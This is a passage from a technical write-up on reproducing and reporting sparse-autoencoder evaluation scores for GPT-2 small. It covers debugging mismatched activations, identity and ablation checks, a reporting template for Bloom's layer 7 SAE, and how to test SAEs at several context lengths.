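**The intact model and its activations.** If the intact losses differ on identical token IDs, the programs use different model weights, precision, position numbers or attention masks, or one of them implements the model incorrectly. If only the padded row differs, the likely cause is the mask or the position numbers.

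The activations can differ even when the losses agree. For each token, the groups can divide the length of the difference vector by the length of the activation. In 32-bit precision, the result should be well below 0.0001. Larger differences often have a recognisable pattern:

| Difference between the activations | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| For each token, all entries differ by the same amount | One program centres the residual stream |
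| One set is a constant multiple of the other | One program has already scaled the SAE's input |
| Directions match, but the ratio of lengths varies by token | One program normalises each vector |
| Vectors match those at a neighbouring hook point | The programs number layers differently |

This comparison shows that the programs differ but not which one is right. Two programs that use the same wrong hook point will match exactly. To find out which is right, the groups have to check the code that trained the SAE or see which activations reproduce its published L0.

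**SAE outputs.** Both programs now encode the same saved activations. It helps to compare both the encoder outputs before the activation function and the latents after it. If the encoder outputs differ by the same vector at every token, one program has probably mishandled a bias. If the encoder outputs match but one program has many more weakly active latents, that program has probably failed to load or apply the thresholds.

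If two programs produce the same reconstructions but their latents differ by a constant factor, either one factor for all latents or a separate one for each, the difference is harmless. The programs have only divided the scale differently between encoder and decoder, and among the usual scores only the L1 norm changes. If the latents agree but the reconstructions don't, the fault is in the decoding. An error that is the same vector at every token comes from a missing or repeated decoder bias. If the reconstructions differ by a constant factor, one program didn't undo its input scaling.

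**Substitution and the identity check.** Before substituting any reconstructions, both groups should test the code that writes vectors back into the model. They replace the SAE with a function that returns its input unchanged, then run the spliced-loss code as usual. The loss at every position must equal the intact model's, apart from rounding. Marks suggested this check to Bloom in 2024.

If the loss changes, the code may be reading at one hook point and writing at another, mixing up positions, or failing to undo its scaling. Lost precision can also change the loss slightly. Converting a bfloat16 activation to 32 bits and back is exact, but a 32-bit activation loses digits if the code converts it to bfloat16 on the way. Comparing the loss at each position is better than comparing averages, because increases at some positions can cancel decreases at others.

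A hook that writes nothing will also pass the identity check. To rule this out, the evaluator writes zeros instead and confirms that the loss rises sharply. The two programs should get the same loss for this ablation, which also gives them a shared baseline for loss recovered.

Both programs then write the same saved reconstructions into the model. If they pass the identity check but get different spliced losses, they may be replacing different positions. For example, one may keep the original activation at the BOS token. Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the first position where the losses differ is normally one that the programs treat differently. Losses at later positions may differ only because they depend on that one.

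**Metric values.** In the last step, both groups load the same activations, reconstructions, masks and losses, and compute every score in 64-bit precision. Any difference larger than rounding error must then come from the formula. Running both explained variance functions on one saved batch would have revealed the mismatch in Heimersheim's K-means comparison.

Scores from such a small batch are poor estimates of the SAE's quality, so the groups still have to run the full evaluation. If the programs' scores match on the batch but clearly differ on the full corpus, the programs probably drew different text, or one of them has an error that depends on how it forms batches or adds up results. The groups can tell which by exchanging the token IDs of their full samples.

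Developers could spare others most of this work by publishing a reference batch with each SAE, containing token IDs, activations, reconstructions and the loss at each position. Users could then check a new loader in minutes without finding another group to compare results with.

### A reporting template

This template lists the choices that can change a score. The second column shows the entries for the published evaluation of Bloom's layer 7 SAE. Some settings come from Neuronpedia's pages for other layers in the same release. "Missing" means the setting is not in the release post's list of settings, Bloom's comments or the settings Neuronpedia shows by default.

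| Entry | Bloom's layer 7 SAE | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2 small; revision missing | Release post |
| Weight processing | Missing; TransformerLens centred the residual stream by default at the time | |
| Hook point | `blocks.7.hook_resid_pre` | Comments; Neuronpedia gives the pattern |
| SAE version | ReLU, 24,576 latents; file revision missing | Neuronpedia |
| Decoder bias and scaling | Code subtracts the bias before encoding; input scaling missing | Comments |
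| Precision | 32-bit SAE; language model's precision missing | Neuronpedia |
| Corpus and split | OpenWebText; choice of documents missing | Release post, Neuronpedia |
| Sequence length | 128 tokens | Comments, Neuronpedia |
| Excluded tokens | Missing, including the treatment of BOS | |
| Formulas | Variance without mean subtraction; order of averaging missing | Comments |
| Ablation baseline | None needed, because the post gives the spliced loss and the intact loss | Release post |
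| Sample size | A small batch at the end of training; size missing | Comments |
| Uncertainty | Missing | |

Several of the missing entries, notably weight processing, excluded tokens and the order of averaging, could affect the gap in explained variance between Marks and Bloom, which is still unexplained. The spliced loss is easier to interpret because its formula is standard and the intact loss is available for comparison.

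Bloom released the SAE's weights in the repository `GPT2-Small-SAEs`, but Neuronpedia points to `GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted`. The second name suggests that only the file format changed, which an evaluator can confirm by checking that both files give the same reconstructions.

An evaluator should write out the formula even for a score with a familiar name. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* does this for its loss score:

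$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{intact}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{intact}}} = 2 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{intact}}}.$$

The post warns readers not to compare this score with SAELens's `ce_loss_score`, which uses a zero-ablation baseline. The formula gives the same result as loss recovered with an ablated loss of twice the intact loss. For Bloom's layer 7 SAE, the formula gives 95.5%, while loss recovered with an ablated loss of 10 is 97.8%. Without the formula and the warning, a reader could easily mistake this gap for a real difference.

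Evaluators can also publish a few totals for each sequence, which let readers compute scores that the paper doesn't report. For sequence $s$, let $v_s$ be the sum of its activation vectors and $Q_s$ the sum of their squared lengths. With $N$ tokens in all, the centred denominator of explained variance is

$$\sum_n \lVert x_n-\mu\rVert^2 = \sum_s Q_s - \frac{1}{N}\Big\lVert \sum_s v_s\Big\rVert^2.$$

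If the file also includes each sequence's token count, squared error, number of active latents and total losses, readers can compute L0, the loss increase, loss recovered and the ratio of totals with or without centring, and can bootstrap all of them over sequences. For GPT-2 small and SAEBench's 3,200 sequences, the file would be about 20 megabytes in 64-bit precision, which matters because the formula subtracts one large number from another. To support the per-token average, an evaluator also has to store the sum of the per-token ratios, because the average can't be computed from the totals.

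### One protocol or several conditions

If every paper used the same protocol, readers could compare scores across papers directly. A fixed protocol also limits selective reporting. An evaluator who tries two corpora, two sequence lengths and two rules for excluding tokens gets eight scores for each SAE and can publish only the best one.

A standard protocol can miss failures outside its own test conditions. SAEBench's core evaluation uses 128-token sequences, so Bloom's GPT-2 small SAEs would pass it despite failing on longer text. Even for the benchmark's own SAEs, the core scores cover only the first eighth of the positions seen in training. A fixed corpus has the same weakness, since an SAE for chat or code may do badly on OpenWebText and still be the best choice for its purpose.

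Automated interpretability scores, which van der Ben and colleagues found to depend heavily on pipeline choices, give another reason to vary the conditions.

Marks proposes reporting the loss increase both at the training length and at arbitrary length. This would warn users about SAEs like Bloom's, but "arbitrary length" is too vague to reproduce. Using a fixed longer length, such as GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, would solve this.

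An evaluator can report the loss increase for positions 1–128 and for later positions from one run on long sequences. The first 128 positions of a 1,024-token sequence have the same activations and predictions as a separate run on those 128 tokens, because the model's computation at each position depends only on that token and earlier ones. This assumes that the SAE chooses the active latents for each token separately. BatchTopK SAEs do this only when they use a fixed threshold.

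The early and late positions contain different text, though, and the end of a document may be easier or harder to predict than its opening. To control for this, the evaluator can score each 1,024-token sequence whole and then again as eight separate 128-token pieces. Suppose the intact and spliced losses are 3.1 and 5.6 on the whole sequences, and 3.4 and 3.5 on the pieces. Splicing then raises the loss by 2.5 with long context and 0.1 with short context, and the text can't explain the gap because it is the same in both runs. The evaluator should exclude the first token of every piece from the averages in both runs, because that token has no earlier context when the pieces are scored separately.

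Testing extra conditions takes little time for the metrics that matter most here. SAEBench's core evaluation takes about 9 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, while the full suite takes about 115 minutes plus nearly three hours of setup. An evaluator who has saved the tensors or the totals can compute alternative formulas without a new run.

A reasonable compromise is for every paper to report results under one common condition, then add results at the SAE's training context length, at a longer length, and on text from its intended use. SAEBench's defaults are the obvious choice for the common condition because results already exist for more than 200 SAEs. For models like GPT-2, evaluators should also report explained variance without the first position, because masking special tokens often leaves that position's outlier in the average.

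Evaluators should choose the extra conditions before seeing any scores, and they should report the result for each condition separately. An average over short and long text would give Bloom's layer 1 SAE a mediocre score that doesn't reflect its performance on either.
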